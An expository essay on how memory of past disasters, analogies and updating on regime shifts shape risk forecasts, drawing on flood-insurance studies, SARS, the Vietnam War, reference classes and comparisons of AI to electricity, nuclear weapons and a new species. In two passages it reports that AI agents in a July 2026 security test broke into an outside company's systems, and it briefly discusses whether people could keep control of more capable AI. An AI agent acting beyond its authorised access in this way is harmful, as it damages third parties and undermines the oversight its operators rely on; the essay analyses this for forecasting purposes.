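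The decline does not prove that people forgot, because Bayes' rule also lowers an estimate during years without a flood. Gallagher simulated homeowners who knew about every declared flood in their county since 1958 and updated their estimates by Bayes' rule. Those estimates did not follow the observed pattern of sales. A model in which homeowners gave more weight to recent floods matched it more closely.

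Sales also rose in communities that escaped a flood but received the same local television stations as the flooded area. The increase was a third as large as in the flooded area and lasted six years. It was no smaller when the two communities had very different histories of flooding, even though the flood was then weaker evidence of the viewers' own risk. The viewers seem to have reacted to a reminder of flooding without considering how relevant it was.

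A community's memory of a flood can fade even if nobody forgets it, because people who remember it may move away and newcomers may never have heard of it. Gallagher found some support for this. Insurance sales fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed fairly high in shrinking ones. But if short local experience were the cause, counties with many newcomers should also have reacted more strongly to a flood, and they did not.

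Federal rules may also explain why insurance take-up falls back after a disaster, because people who receive disaster aid may have to keep flood insurance for three years. Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, cite a 2017 study by Kousky, who found that policies rose by 7 to 14 per cent in the year after major storms and returned to normal after three years. Kousky attributed most of the increase to the aid requirement. If so, much of the later decline came from the requirement ending rather than from people forgetting. But the requirement is a poor explanation for the increase among television viewers outside the disaster area, who had no damage for which to claim aid.

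Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, studied only places where flood insurance is voluntary. Sales rose by 7 per cent in the year after a declared disaster, and the effect was gone after five years. It faded sooner in inland states than in states on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. The effect was much larger if there had been a flood the year before.

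New York is an exception to the usual fading. Hurricane Sandy flooded large parts of the city in October 2012, including many homes outside the official flood zone, the area with at least a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year. Within 250 metres of the zone's edge, about 30 per cent of buildings other than apartment blocks flooded. Petkov and Ortega found that flood insurance sales rose sharply both inside the zone and just beyond it. The increase disappeared within three years inside the zone but lasted for a decade or more outside it.

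One explanation is that people outside the zone learned more from the storm, because the official map had given them little warning, whereas residents inside the zone already knew they were at risk. Under Bayes' rule, people outside the zone should then change their beliefs more, and for longer. Petkov and Ortega favour this explanation, but they also note that insurance was cheaper outside the zone, so people inside it may have dropped their policies because of the cost. The evidence also comes from only one very large storm in one city.

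It is hard to say whether homeowners who dropped their insurance made a mistake. Most researchers think too few Americans insure against floods. But most homeowners in the programme paid premiums 30 to 40 per cent above the expected damage, and Gallagher accepts that some people may buy too much cover just after a flood. Homeowners may underestimate the risk before a flood and overestimate it afterwards.

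### Settlements after great floods

Over several generations, a community loses everyone who saw the disaster. In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) studied what happens after that in 1,293 towns and villages in what is now the Czech Republic. They picked seven extreme floods on the Vltava river between 1118 and 1845 and measured how high each new settlement stood above the nearest watercourse.

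Settlements founded in the 25 years after a flood stood higher than those founded in the 25 years before it. In the next 25 years, new settlements were again built at about the pre-flood height. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses and that chronicles have little effect on where ordinary people build. The engineers at Onagawa did use centuries-old tsunami records, but looking for such records was part of their job.

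Height above the water is an indirect measure of memory. People needed water every day, while a great flood came once in several generations, so a settlement's founder might have remembered the last flood and still chosen the riverbank. Safe land also became scarce as the population grew. Fanta and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

The comparison with other regions is also somewhat unclear, because new settlements outside the Vltava basin moved uphill too, and farther. Fanta and colleagues suggest that most of these floods struck much of Central Europe, so people in other regions also had disasters to remember. That is plausible, but it means the study has no comparison group of settlements unaffected by floods. The share of new settlements inside modern flood zones also did not differ significantly overall between the years before and after a flood.

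### SARS and the response to COVID-19

The memory of an epidemic can apparently last longer. SARS, a severe lung disease, spread from China to 28 other countries and territories in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774 people. A closely related virus causes COVID-19. Ru, Yang and Zou (2020) asked in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* whether places that had experienced SARS reacted sooner to COVID-19.

In late January 2020, most countries had no cases of COVID-19. From 20 to 31 January, "SARS" made up twice as large a share of Google searches in the 28 places outside mainland China that had recorded SARS cases as in 150 others. In the ten with SARS deaths, the share was five times as high as elsewhere. People in places that had had SARS also searched more for "coronavirus". Elsewhere, interest picked up only in March, when the disease was spreading rapidly outside China.

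Governments showed a similar difference. Ru and colleagues examined how soon 142 countries imposed their strictest measures as their own cases rose. The link between case numbers and school closures was about 115 per cent stronger in countries that had SARS deaths than in the rest, and the link with workplace closures was 195 per cent stronger. The published version of the study, *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), also reports that people in countries with SARS experience complied better with social distancing rules.

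Places that had SARS in 2003 tend to be close to China or trade heavily with it, and either fact could explain early concern about an outbreak in Wuhan. Ru and colleagues controlled for trade with China and differences between continents, and they found the same pattern when they left out Asia. However, the strongest results depend on about ten places with SARS deaths, which may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways, such as having better health agencies before 2003.

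The lessons of the first epidemic seem to have lasted the 17 years until the second, longer than a typical flood affects insurance sales. Part of the reason may be that governments can store lessons in laws, emergency plans and stocks of equipment, which remain after officials retire. But the Google data suggest that ordinary people remembered too.

Their early reaction was fortunate, but it does not show that memory generally improves judgement. If COVID-19 had died out as quickly as SARS, the same closures might have looked like an overreaction.

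### Rare events that people experience and rare events they read about

Psychologists can study memory and rare events more precisely in a laboratory, where they set the true probability. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between two gambles. Half of the students read the exact odds. The others saw two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice that counted.

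In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average. It was chosen by 64 per cent of the students who read the odds and 28 per cent of those who learned them by pressing buttons. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students acted as if rare events were more likely than they were when they had read about them, and less likely when they had relied on experience.

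The main cause was that students stopped pressing too soon. They typically pressed each button about seven times. A loss with a 10 per cent chance of appearing on each press has a 48 per cent chance of not appearing in seven presses. In the problem above, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its true rate chose to risk it, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least that often.

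The students also gave more weight to recent results. The second half of each student's sample predicted 75 per cent of the final choices, while the first half predicted 59 per cent. This further reduces the weight given to rare events, since they are unlikely to be among the last few things a person has seen.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's 2006 objection that sampling might fully explain the laboratory result. If people with short samples have usually seen too few rare events, they may be judging correctly from poor evidence. The result would then have the same cause as a low estimate from a short historical record and would involve no psychological bias.

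*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. It found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, which largely supports Fox and Hadar. But some of the gap remained even with almost all of the sampling error removed. When one option was safe and the other risky, people also seemed to weigh probabilities differently depending on how they had learned them.

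These experiments may not be a good guide to whether people will exaggerate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, even though such a catastrophe is known only from description. Participants read an exact figure that they had every reason to believe, while experts disagree widely about the chance of, say, an engineered pandemic. The rarest event in the 2004 experiment also had a probability of 2.5 per cent, and people may overweight a chance of that size but still treat 1 in 10,000 as zero, as the threshold heuristic predicts.

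People also rarely rely on description alone. In an example from Hertwig and colleagues, parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child may have read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine. Their doctor knows the same figure but has also seen many children with no side effects.

In experiments that give people both a description of the odds and experience of the results, the experience soon outweighs the description. People choosing between a certain loss of 1 point and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 tend at first to accept the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of seeing the results, most prefer the gamble. Someone who reads a warning about a new technology and then uses it safely every day is in a similar position. The warning may influence them strongly in the first week and very little a year later, even though a year of safe use is weak evidence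 against a catastrophe that would happen only once.

### Risks with no disaster to remember

In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied studies of flood plains to dangers that threaten all of humanity. The studies suggested that residents treat the worst flood they have known as a limit on what could happen, and that dams and levees make people careless about large floods by preventing the smaller ones. Yudkowsky argued that societies that have experienced only small disasters likewise fail to take larger risks seriously. Since nobody has lived through human extinction, he expected people to underestimate the risk of it.

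The argument applies findings about householders to a very different kind of judgement. Availability could also have the opposite effect, because people can imagine events as well as remember them. Someone who has seen many films about killer robots or deadly viruses has many fictional examples to draw on and might overestimate the risk. The flood studies cannot show which effect is stronger for extinction, and there is no record to check people's estimates against.

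Smaller incidents may still change how people see a larger danger. In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a security test broke into an outside company's computer systems, which gave the public a recent, real example of AI doing serious unauthorised harm. A survey would have to ask the same people the same questions shortly before and after the incident to measure its effect on beliefs. If concern about AI follows the pattern of American flood insurance, it should jump and then decline over the next three to nine years unless something similar happens.

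The right size for such a jump depends on the incident's likelihood ratio, so even a large one would not necessarily be an overreaction. A later decline would also be ambiguous, since developers might have fixed the weaknesses the agents exploited. Researchers could learn more by asking separately about the risk of another break-in and the risk of a global catastrophe, because someone who has thought carefully about the evidence might raise the first estimate a lot and the second only a little.

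### Keeping a danger in view

One remedy is to state a risk over a longer period, for example as 33 per cent over a power plant's 40-year life instead of 1 per cent a year. Both figures describe the same risk, but only 33 per cent is clearly too large to treat as zero. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested this in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978). People who read about the risk of injury over a lifetime of driving had more favourable attitudes to seat belts than people who read about the risk on a single trip. However, attitudes are easier to change than habits, and the longer period magnifies any error in the yearly figure.

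Another approach is to supply the missing experience through simulation. A computer could show someone who lives by a river 500 years of floods in a few minutes, including about five once-in-a-century floods. This should help, since small samples are the main cause of underweighting in the laboratory, although the results from Wulff and colleagues suggest that it would not remove the whole effect. Simulation works best for a river with good records. For a disaster that has never happened, the programmer has to guess the probability, and users may vividly remember the simulated events without recognizing that their frequency was a guess.

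Rules can keep protection in place when concern fades. Gallagher suggests flood insurance that lasts for several years or renews automatically, so that people who buy it after a flood stay covered once they stop thinking about floods. In New York, insurance inside the flood zone returned to its earlier level after the three-year insurance requirement ended. A permanent rule would avoid this, but lawmakers are most likely to write one in the months after a disaster, so it would also preserve any overreaction from that period.

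If Haldane's banker was right, longer data and more vivid scenarios would not help, because staff already understood the danger and expected to gain nothing by reporting it. A regulator could instead choose the scenario, for example a 3.8 per cent fall in GDP, and require every bank to publish its result. No bank would then lose business to a less cautious rival for having run the test.

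## How analogies set the starting point

A forecaster who remembers a past disaster still has to decide what it is an example of, as the designers of Fukushima Daiichi did with the 1960 Chilean earthquake.

Forecasting by analogy usually begins when a past case comes to mind, often because it is famous or shares some obvious feature with the present. The forecaster starts by expecting the same outcome, then adjusts for the differences. If people adjust from cases as they adjust from numbers in the anchoring experiments, they will adjust too little.

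### Munich, Korea and the decision to fight in Vietnam

On 21 July 1965, President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers to discuss sending 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against it. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, said that staying out carried the greater risk of a third world war. "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" he asked, referring to the 1938 agreement in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

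Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, writes reasoning by analogy as AX:BX::AY:BY. Events A and B share feature X, and A also had feature Y, so B will have Y too. In Lodge's version, Western leaders gave way at Munich (X) and a world war followed (Y), so giving way in Vietnam would lead to another world war. The formula leaves out how often X leads to Y. Governments often give way to rivals, and very few of those retreats have ended in a world war. Taken literally, a reference class containing only Munich implies a 100 per cent probability of war.

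Khong interviewed senior officials and read newly declassified documents. He argues that analogies to Munich, Korea and Dien Bien Phu can account for the American choices. In Korea, American troops had driven back a communist invasion of the South in 1950, but China entered the war when they advanced towards its border. Officials who saw Vietnam as another Korea had reason both to send troops and to escalate slowly. Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, suggested that the Americans would lose as well.

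Anchored forecasters tend to adjust too little for differences between the past case and the present one. Ball tried to make that adjustment in a memorandum of October 1964, arguing that South Vietnam differed from Korea because the United Nations had authorised the Korean War, and South Korea had a stable government and soldiers who were ready to fight. His colleagues knew about these differences and still expected intervention to work.

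Sceptics think leaders pick analogies to justify decisions they have already made. Khong therefore counted analogies in private discussions as well as in public speeches, since officials had no need to persuade voters in private. They still had to persuade the president, however, so the private record contains some advocacy too. The details of the policy are better evidence. The Munich analogy would have supported almost any forceful response, whereas the Korea analogy fits the gradual escalation that Johnson chose. Even so, a cautious president might have escalated gradually out of worry about China, without thinking of Korea.

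Khong's other examples suggest that each generation tends to start from the latest disaster. British and French leaders believed that rigid diplomacy and overreaction had caused the First World War, so they made concessions to Germany in the 1930s. After that failed, President Truman saw North Korea's invasion of the South as a repeat of the aggression of the 1930s, and the British prime minister Anthony Eden saw the Egyptian leader who seized the Suez Canal in 1956 as another Hitler. In the 1980s, critics of American policy in Nicaragua warned of "another Vietnam".

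During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy rejected an air strike partly because he feared repeating the mistakes of 1914 and partly because it might look like Pearl Harbor in reverse. He used the two cases to find dangers in a plan that some of his advisers favoured, which is a safer use of history than predicting an outcome from a single resemblance.

### The reference-class problem

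Forecasters can avoid relying on a single case by collecting more, but they then have to decide which cases belong together. Every event falls into many classes, and the outcome may be common in some and rare in others. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Feynman disagreed over it with the NASA officials who refused to count uncrewed rockets.

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that a new technology will cause a global catastrophe in the next ten years. The technology resembles four classes of past cases. The forecaster gives each class a weight, which is the probability that the class describes the process now at work. The figures here are invented.

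| Ten-year risk in the class | Weight | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 0.07 points |
| 1% | 20% | 0.20 points |
| 10% | 8% | 0.80 points |
| 20% | 2% | 0.40 points |
| **Average** | | **1.47%** |

The average is about 1.5 per cent. Over four-fifths of it comes from the 10 and 20 per cent classes, which together have only a tenth of the weight. A forecaster who uses only the most likely class will say 0.1 per cent, which is too low by a factor of about 15. The error in this example comes entirely from treating the most probable class as certain, since the forecaster hasn't misjudged any class or forgotten any disaster.

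Most arguments about the safest class would barely change the average. If new research proved that class carried no risk, the average would fall only from 1.47 to 1.40 per cent, but moving 2 percentage points of weight from the safest class to the most dangerous would raise it to 1.87 per cent. Quiet years make little difference either. The ten-year risk is still 1.3 per cent after one quiet decade and 0.9 per cent after five.

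When the weights are the probabilities of different processes, exactly one of which is real, the laws of probability require a plain average of the forecasts, using those weights. Some forecasters instead average the logarithms of the odds, which in this case gives 0.26 per cent. That method can be sensible for pooling the opinions of several experts.

The drawback is that a small weight on a high-risk class can dominate the result, and small weights are the hardest to justify. Inventing a fifth class with a 50 per cent risk and giving it a weight of 2 per cent adds about one percentage point to the estimate. A forecaster should therefore be able to name the mechanism the technology shares with the cases in a class, and should drop the class if there is none.

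Planners can also prepare for the dangerous reference classes without agreeing on how much weight each deserves. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend this for advanced AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They compare it to military planning for an attack that most officers consider unlikely, and they warn planners not to anchor on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". This avoids false precision, but somebody still has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to fund.

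### AI as the new electricity

Writers have compared AI to fire, climate change and first contact with aliens. The comparisons that matter most for forecasting risk are with electricity, nuclear weapons, the industrial revolution and the arrival of a more capable species, because they suggest very different speeds and degrees of harm.

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for electricity as an analogy for AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include ones with large effects, such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because a new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations then have to change how they work. They also expect its downsides, such as inequality, to resemble those of earlier technologies.

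In a talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan described how factories adopted electricity. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric generator and changed nothing else, which did not work. It took 40 years to develop a better arrangement, with power delivered wherever it was needed and the factory organized around the assembly line. He sees signs of the same delay in AI. When his team tested models released over roughly two years, accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability, which includes whether a model succeeds at the same task every time, had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

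The analogy is weakest for deliberate harm. The journalist Derek Thompson made this point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), where he accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly but not that its dangers were normal. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt anything. The 40 years that factories needed are therefore no guide to how soon someone could use AI in an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about misuse for a separate reason, which is that society can strengthen its defences, as it did against computer worms.

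Accidents may also come early. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, but the AI agents that broke into an outside company's systems in July 2026 did so during a test. Even if such a test counts as deployment, serious harm can happen long before most organisations have adopted the technology.

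Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. A reader can accept their median and still give some weight to a much worse class, which may account for most of the risk, as in the table above. Narayanan also says the framework holds until some discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He doubts that even this would have sudden effects, because many limits lie outside the laboratory. For example, new medical treatments often need clinical trials lasting 10 to 15 years.

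### AI as the new nuclear weapon

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI should be compared to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which are useful but can also cause catastrophes, rather than to electricity. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard read the remark and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Twelve years later the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. A base rate drawn from earlier explosives would not have predicted how soon these bombs arrived or how powerful they were.

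People retell the story because Rutherford was wrong, though. Experts have also dismissed many inventions that never worked, but those dismissals are rarely retold. The later history of nuclear weapons is also mixed evidence, with alarming near misses but no use in war since 1945.

Nuclear weapons and AI differ greatly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, sets out the main criticisms of the analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also harder to detect, and private companies do much of the research. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the core techniques of AI are well known and rivals can catch up within months.

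Some of these differences make AI safer, and others make it more dangerous. A technology with many peaceful uses is less harmful in its average use. But *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), which compares AI to nuclear technology in its consequences, not its physics, points out that AI models spread cheaply once a developer releases them. Governments kept nuclear weapons to a handful of states partly by controlling materials, so AI forecasts based on that success may be too optimistic.

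Hatz's defense of the nuclear analogy does not require AI to resemble nuclear technology. Hatz argues that strategists can use the analogy to borrow concepts such as deterrence, identify policies that would fail, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. For example, in 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a modern negotiator can learn from that whatever AI turns out to be. But these uses do not produce a probability, and a forecaster who takes a rate of catastrophe from nuclear history does need the two cases to be similar.

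### AI as an industrial revolution or a new species

The research group LawAI uses the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The best reason for this comparison is that the industrial revolution changed the rate of economic growth. A forecaster in 1750 who extended the trend of earlier centuries would have missed that change. But the industrial revolution unfolded over generations, and its harms, such as dangerous factories and crowded cities, built up gradually.

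LawAI thinks transformative AI could realistically arrive within ten years, so it uses the industrial revolution as a guide to the size of the change but not its pace. Narayanan also compares AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution, but expects the change to take decades. The history of that revolution cannot settle which of them is right, because they disagree about whether AI will spread at the same pace as steam power did.

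Steam engines took over work that needed muscle, and people moved into work that needed thought. If machines take over much of the thinking as well, it is unclear what people would move into. Narayanan expects them to direct the machines, much as a crane operator does. He points out that programming tools have become far more powerful since machine code, while employment in software has grown about 10,000-fold. But those tools all left the direction to people, and a system that could also do the directing would be a new case. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* similarly objects that "normal" is the wrong word if AI systems eventually replace people in much of human endeavour, even if the change takes decades.

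The comparison with a more capable species implies the gravest harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that gorillas are stronger than humans, yet their survival now depends on human choices. Humans have also wiped out many species without meaning to, by using the land for something else. If humans gained this power through intelligence, building something more intelligent could put them in the gorillas' position.

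The species analogy is a poor guide to speed, because humans took tens of thousands of years to spread around the world. People who expect a sudden change rely on the separate claim that AI systems will accelerate their own development.

The main difference is that no species designed the one that overtook it. Developers decide how to train an AI system, and they can test it and switch it off. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people can and should stay in control, and they think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. How reassuring this is depends on how well the controls work. The July 2026 break-in is evidence that they sometimes fail, but it isn't evidence that people couldn't regain control of a more capable system.

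A forecaster can use different comparisons for different questions. Electricity is a reasonable starting point for how soon offices will reorganise around AI, while the history of dangerous weapons is more relevant to misuse. Loss of control has no good historical record, so forecasts of it have to rely on reasoning about mechanisms. Researchers have brought together people with opposing views of AI risk to find out which mechanisms they disagree about. Data on how quickly technologies improve can help with estimates of pace.

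### The warning against "this time is different"

Economists have a well-known objection to setting the historical record aside. In *This Time Is Different* (2009), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff studied financial crises in 66 countries over eight centuries and found that before many of them, investors and officials had explained why the old rules no longer applied. In the 1970s, lenders to developing countries pointed to high commodity prices and low real interest rates. Before 2007, Americans pointed to better monetary policy and to new securities that were supposed to spread mortgage risk.

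Such a list of crises alone does not show how strong a warning sign the claim is, because people may also make it in calm periods, when no crisis follows. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 10 per cent, and people said "this time is different" before 90 per cent of past crises. If they also said it in 60 per cent of calm periods, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and hearing the claim should raise the chance of a crisis to about 14 per cent. If they said it in 10 per cent of calm periods, the ratio is 9 and the chance rises to 50 per cent.

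In finance, the warning against believing that "this time is different" supports caution because the record is full of crises, and anyone who believes it is assuming that a high base rate no longer applies. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the record contains only quiet years, so the same warning would support complacency by discouraging people from raising their estimates of the risk. Both cases can come up in a single conversation about AI. An investor who believes that AI companies have escaped the usual cycle of boom and crash should take Reinhart and Rogoff's evidence on financial crises seriously, but that evidence is no reason to dismiss the possibility of an unprecedented accident.

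The political scientist Yascha Mounk describes the opposite mistake. According to a theory that was respected in 2016, party elites effectively choose American presidential candidates, but Donald Trump won the Republican nomination that year without their support. Mounk believes social scientists had learned to explain stable periods well and had come to overestimate stability. He thinks they are now repeating the error by reading recent data uncritically to predict the effects of AI. He also chose his examples selectively, picking political upsets and leaving out the many elections that went as expected.

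A claim that something is different is easier to judge when the person making it specifies what has changed. Before 2007, regulators could have checked the claim that new securities had moved mortgage risk out of the banks, and many banks turned out to be holding a great deal of that risk. Similarly, a reader can ask someone who says AI will spread faster than electricity did which of the old delays no longer applies, and ask someone who expects the same delays what still causes them.

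### Whether structured comparisons improve forecasts

Researchers have tested whether using analogies more systematically produces better forecasts. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight real conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Other experts listed several past cases, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched each case's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived the forecast from those answers.

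With this procedure, 46 per cent of forecasts were right. The figure rose to 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Collaboration between experts did not help. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a summary of related work by the same researchers, reports that structured analogies reduced error by 39 per cent when experts could think of at least two cases, and that a form of role-playing reduced it by 47 per cent.

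The procedure addresses two of the problems in the Vietnam debate, because it makes experts look beyond the first case that comes to mind and doesn't leave the final step to someone who may already have a favourite. But the 60 per cent figure partly reflects who those experts were, since people with first-hand experience and several relevant cases in mind might have done better with any method. Eight conflicts are also a small sample, and the experts chose among a few possible decisions, which is far easier than estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

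Large construction projects provide much more data. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. On average, costs exceeded the estimates by 45 per cent for railways, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 per cent for roads. In reference-class forecasting, a planner looks up how far similar projects went over budget and adds a matching percentage to the new estimate, rather than asking engineers what might go wrong this time. Under British guidance from 2004, a railway planner willing to accept a 20 per cent chance of going over budget would add 57 per cent.

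Edinburgh's tram line was an early trial. Its promoters estimated that it would cost £255 million, or about £320 million with an allowance for surprises. Adding 57 per cent to the first figure gave £400 million. The line opened in 2014, shorter than planned, at a cost of £776 million. The correction closed less than a fifth of the gap between the promoters' £320 million and the final cost, although inflation explains some of the rest.

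This one result cannot discredit the method, because one railway in five should exceed the higher budget even if the percentage is exactly right. A planner can check the percentage against dozens of finished railways, but nobody can do the same for a global catastrophe.

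## How people update when a regime may have changed

After a forecaster chooses a starting point, some of the new evidence may be the first sign that the old regime has ended. Companies have both overreacted and underreacted to such signs. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to an X-ray production method, decided that the whole industry was about to change, and shifted significant resources to the new method, but the change did not come. A decade earlier the bicycle maker Schwinn had dismissed the mountain bike as a fad. As a result, it lost its lead in the American market, and the mistake contributed to its bankruptcy.

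Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tell the stories of Xerox and Schwinn but warn readers to treat them with caution, because nobody can calculate what either company should have believed at the time. Massey and Wu therefore built an artificial setting in which a regime can shift and the correct belief is always known.

### The two urns

A computer draws balls one at a time from one of two urns, starting with the red urn. In one version, 75 per cent of the balls in the red urn are red and 25 per cent are blue, and the blue urn has the opposite mix. Before every draw, including the first, there is a fixed chance that the computer switches to the blue urn, and it never switches back. Participants can see the contents of both urns and the switching chance on the screen throughout, but not which urn is in use. After each ball, they state the probability that the computer has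 switched.

Calculating the correct answer takes two steps per ball. Let p be the probability, as of the previous ball, that the computer has already switched, and let q be the chance that it switches before the next draw if it hasn't yet. The probability first rises to p + (1 − p)q, because the computer may have switched just before the new draw. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of a switch by the likelihood ratio d (3 for the 75/25 urns) after a blue ball, or divides them by d after a red one.

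Suppose q is 5 per cent and the first three balls are blue. The odds of a switch before the first draw are 1 to 19. The first blue ball triples them to 3 to 19, a probability of 14 per cent. The chance of a switch before the second draw raises this to 18 per cent, and the second blue ball raises it to 40 per cent. The third blue ball takes it to 69 per cent. If the fourth ball were red, the probability would fall to 44 per cent.

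The same sequence of balls can imply very different probabilities that a switch has occurred. With a 20 per cent switching chance and 90/10 urns, one blue ball raises the probability to 69 per cent and a second raises it to 96 per cent. With a 2 per cent chance and 60/40 urns, the probability passes 50 per cent only after seven blue balls in a row.

### Too little movement, and too little variation

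For their first study, Massey and Wu recruited 40 people at the University of Chicago. The median participant had taken three courses in mathematics or statistics. The study had 12 conditions, which combined four switching chances (2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent) with three pairs of urns (60/40, 75/25 and 90/10). Each participant judged 18 sequences of ten balls and earned money under a proper scoring rule.

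Massey and Wu calculated each correct revision from the participant's own previous estimate, so an earlier mistake did not count twice. After a blue ball, a signal of change, the median revision was .084 when it should have been .158. By this measure, participants underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions.

In percentage points, the shortfall was largest where shifts were likely and signals were clear. With a 20 per cent switching chance and 90/10 urns, participants' estimates rose by 11.6 points instead of the required 23.1. With a 2 per cent chance and 60/40 urns, they rose by 2.2 points instead of 5.6. The first shortfall was larger because a larger revision was due, but participants made half of that revision, compared with only two-fifths in the second case. Proportionally, the underreaction was therefore slightly worse where shifts were rare.

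A fitted model that multiplies q by a factor α and raises d to the power β gives a better test. Both α and β equal 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. For switching chances of 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent, α was 1.69, 1.16, 0.71 and 0.50. Participants acted as if a 2 per cent chance were 3.4 per cent and a 20 per cent chance were 10 per cent, so a tenfold difference became threefold. For the 60/40, 75/25 and 90/10 urns, β was 1.78, 0.95 and 0.78. Participants acted as if a blue ball from the 60/40 urns multiplied the odds by 2.1 instead of the correct 1.5, and one from the 90/10 urns by 5.6 instead of 9.

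The table applies these parameters to a sequence that begins with two blue balls.

| Switching chance | Urns | Correct probability of a switch | Probability implied by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60/40 | 7% | 18% |
| 2% | 90/10 | 65% | 57% |
| 20% | 60/40 | 52% | 43% |
| 20% | 90/10 | 96% | 82% |

The 18 per cent in the top row is an overreaction, although the direct measure showed slight underreaction in that condition. Both can be true because participants hardly lowered their estimates after red balls, so estimates could drift too high even if each upward step was too small. The median change after a red ball was a rise of 0.1 points, when it should have been a fall of 2.8.

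### System neglect

This is system neglect, Massey and Wu's term for reacting more to signals than to the system that produces them. People notice the balls, which are vivid and change with every draw, more than the numbers that describe the urns.

The hypothesis predicts more underreaction where change is likely and signals are clear, and more overreaction where change is rare and signals are noisy. It only predicts how these conditions compare, so it would still hold if people underreacted everywhere, as long as they underreacted least where change is rare and signals are noisy.

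The rarity of a regime shift on its own pushes people towards overreaction, because they treat a small switching chance as larger than it is. In a stable world most apparent signs of change are false alarms, and someone who gives them the same weight as in an unstable world will repeatedly conclude that the regime has changed when it has not. The clarity of the signal also matters. In the table, a forecaster facing a 2 per cent switching chance overreacts to noisy signals but underreacts to clear ones.

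But a 2 per cent chance per draw is not very rare, since it adds up to 18 per cent over ten draws. For far smaller chances, the threshold heuristic would lead to the opposite mistake, because it treats them as zero and, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise odds of zero. The urn experiments did not test switching chances that small.

### The same people, asked differently

Random mistakes could produce a similar pattern. If the correct answer is close to 100 per cent, a careless participant can only guess too low, which looks like underreaction. Massey and Wu removed this possibility in their second study by making the correct final answer close to 40, 50 or 60 per cent in every condition. For example, with a 5 per cent switching chance and 60/40 urns, the correct answer after three red balls and then three blue ones is 41 per cent. With a 15 per cent chance and 80/20 urns, it is also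 41 per cent after red, red, blue, red, blue, red.

The 32 participants thought there was more evidence of a shift in streaks like the first, where the balls suggested a shift but the system did not. System neglect correctly predicted 23 of the 27 comparisons between conditions. The correct answer was the same in every condition, which also resolves the doubt about percentage points. Massey and Wu had to choose the sequences instead of drawing them at random, so some were not typical of the urns that supposedly produced them. They think this is unlikely to explain the result, because participants would have had to understand the urns well to notice.

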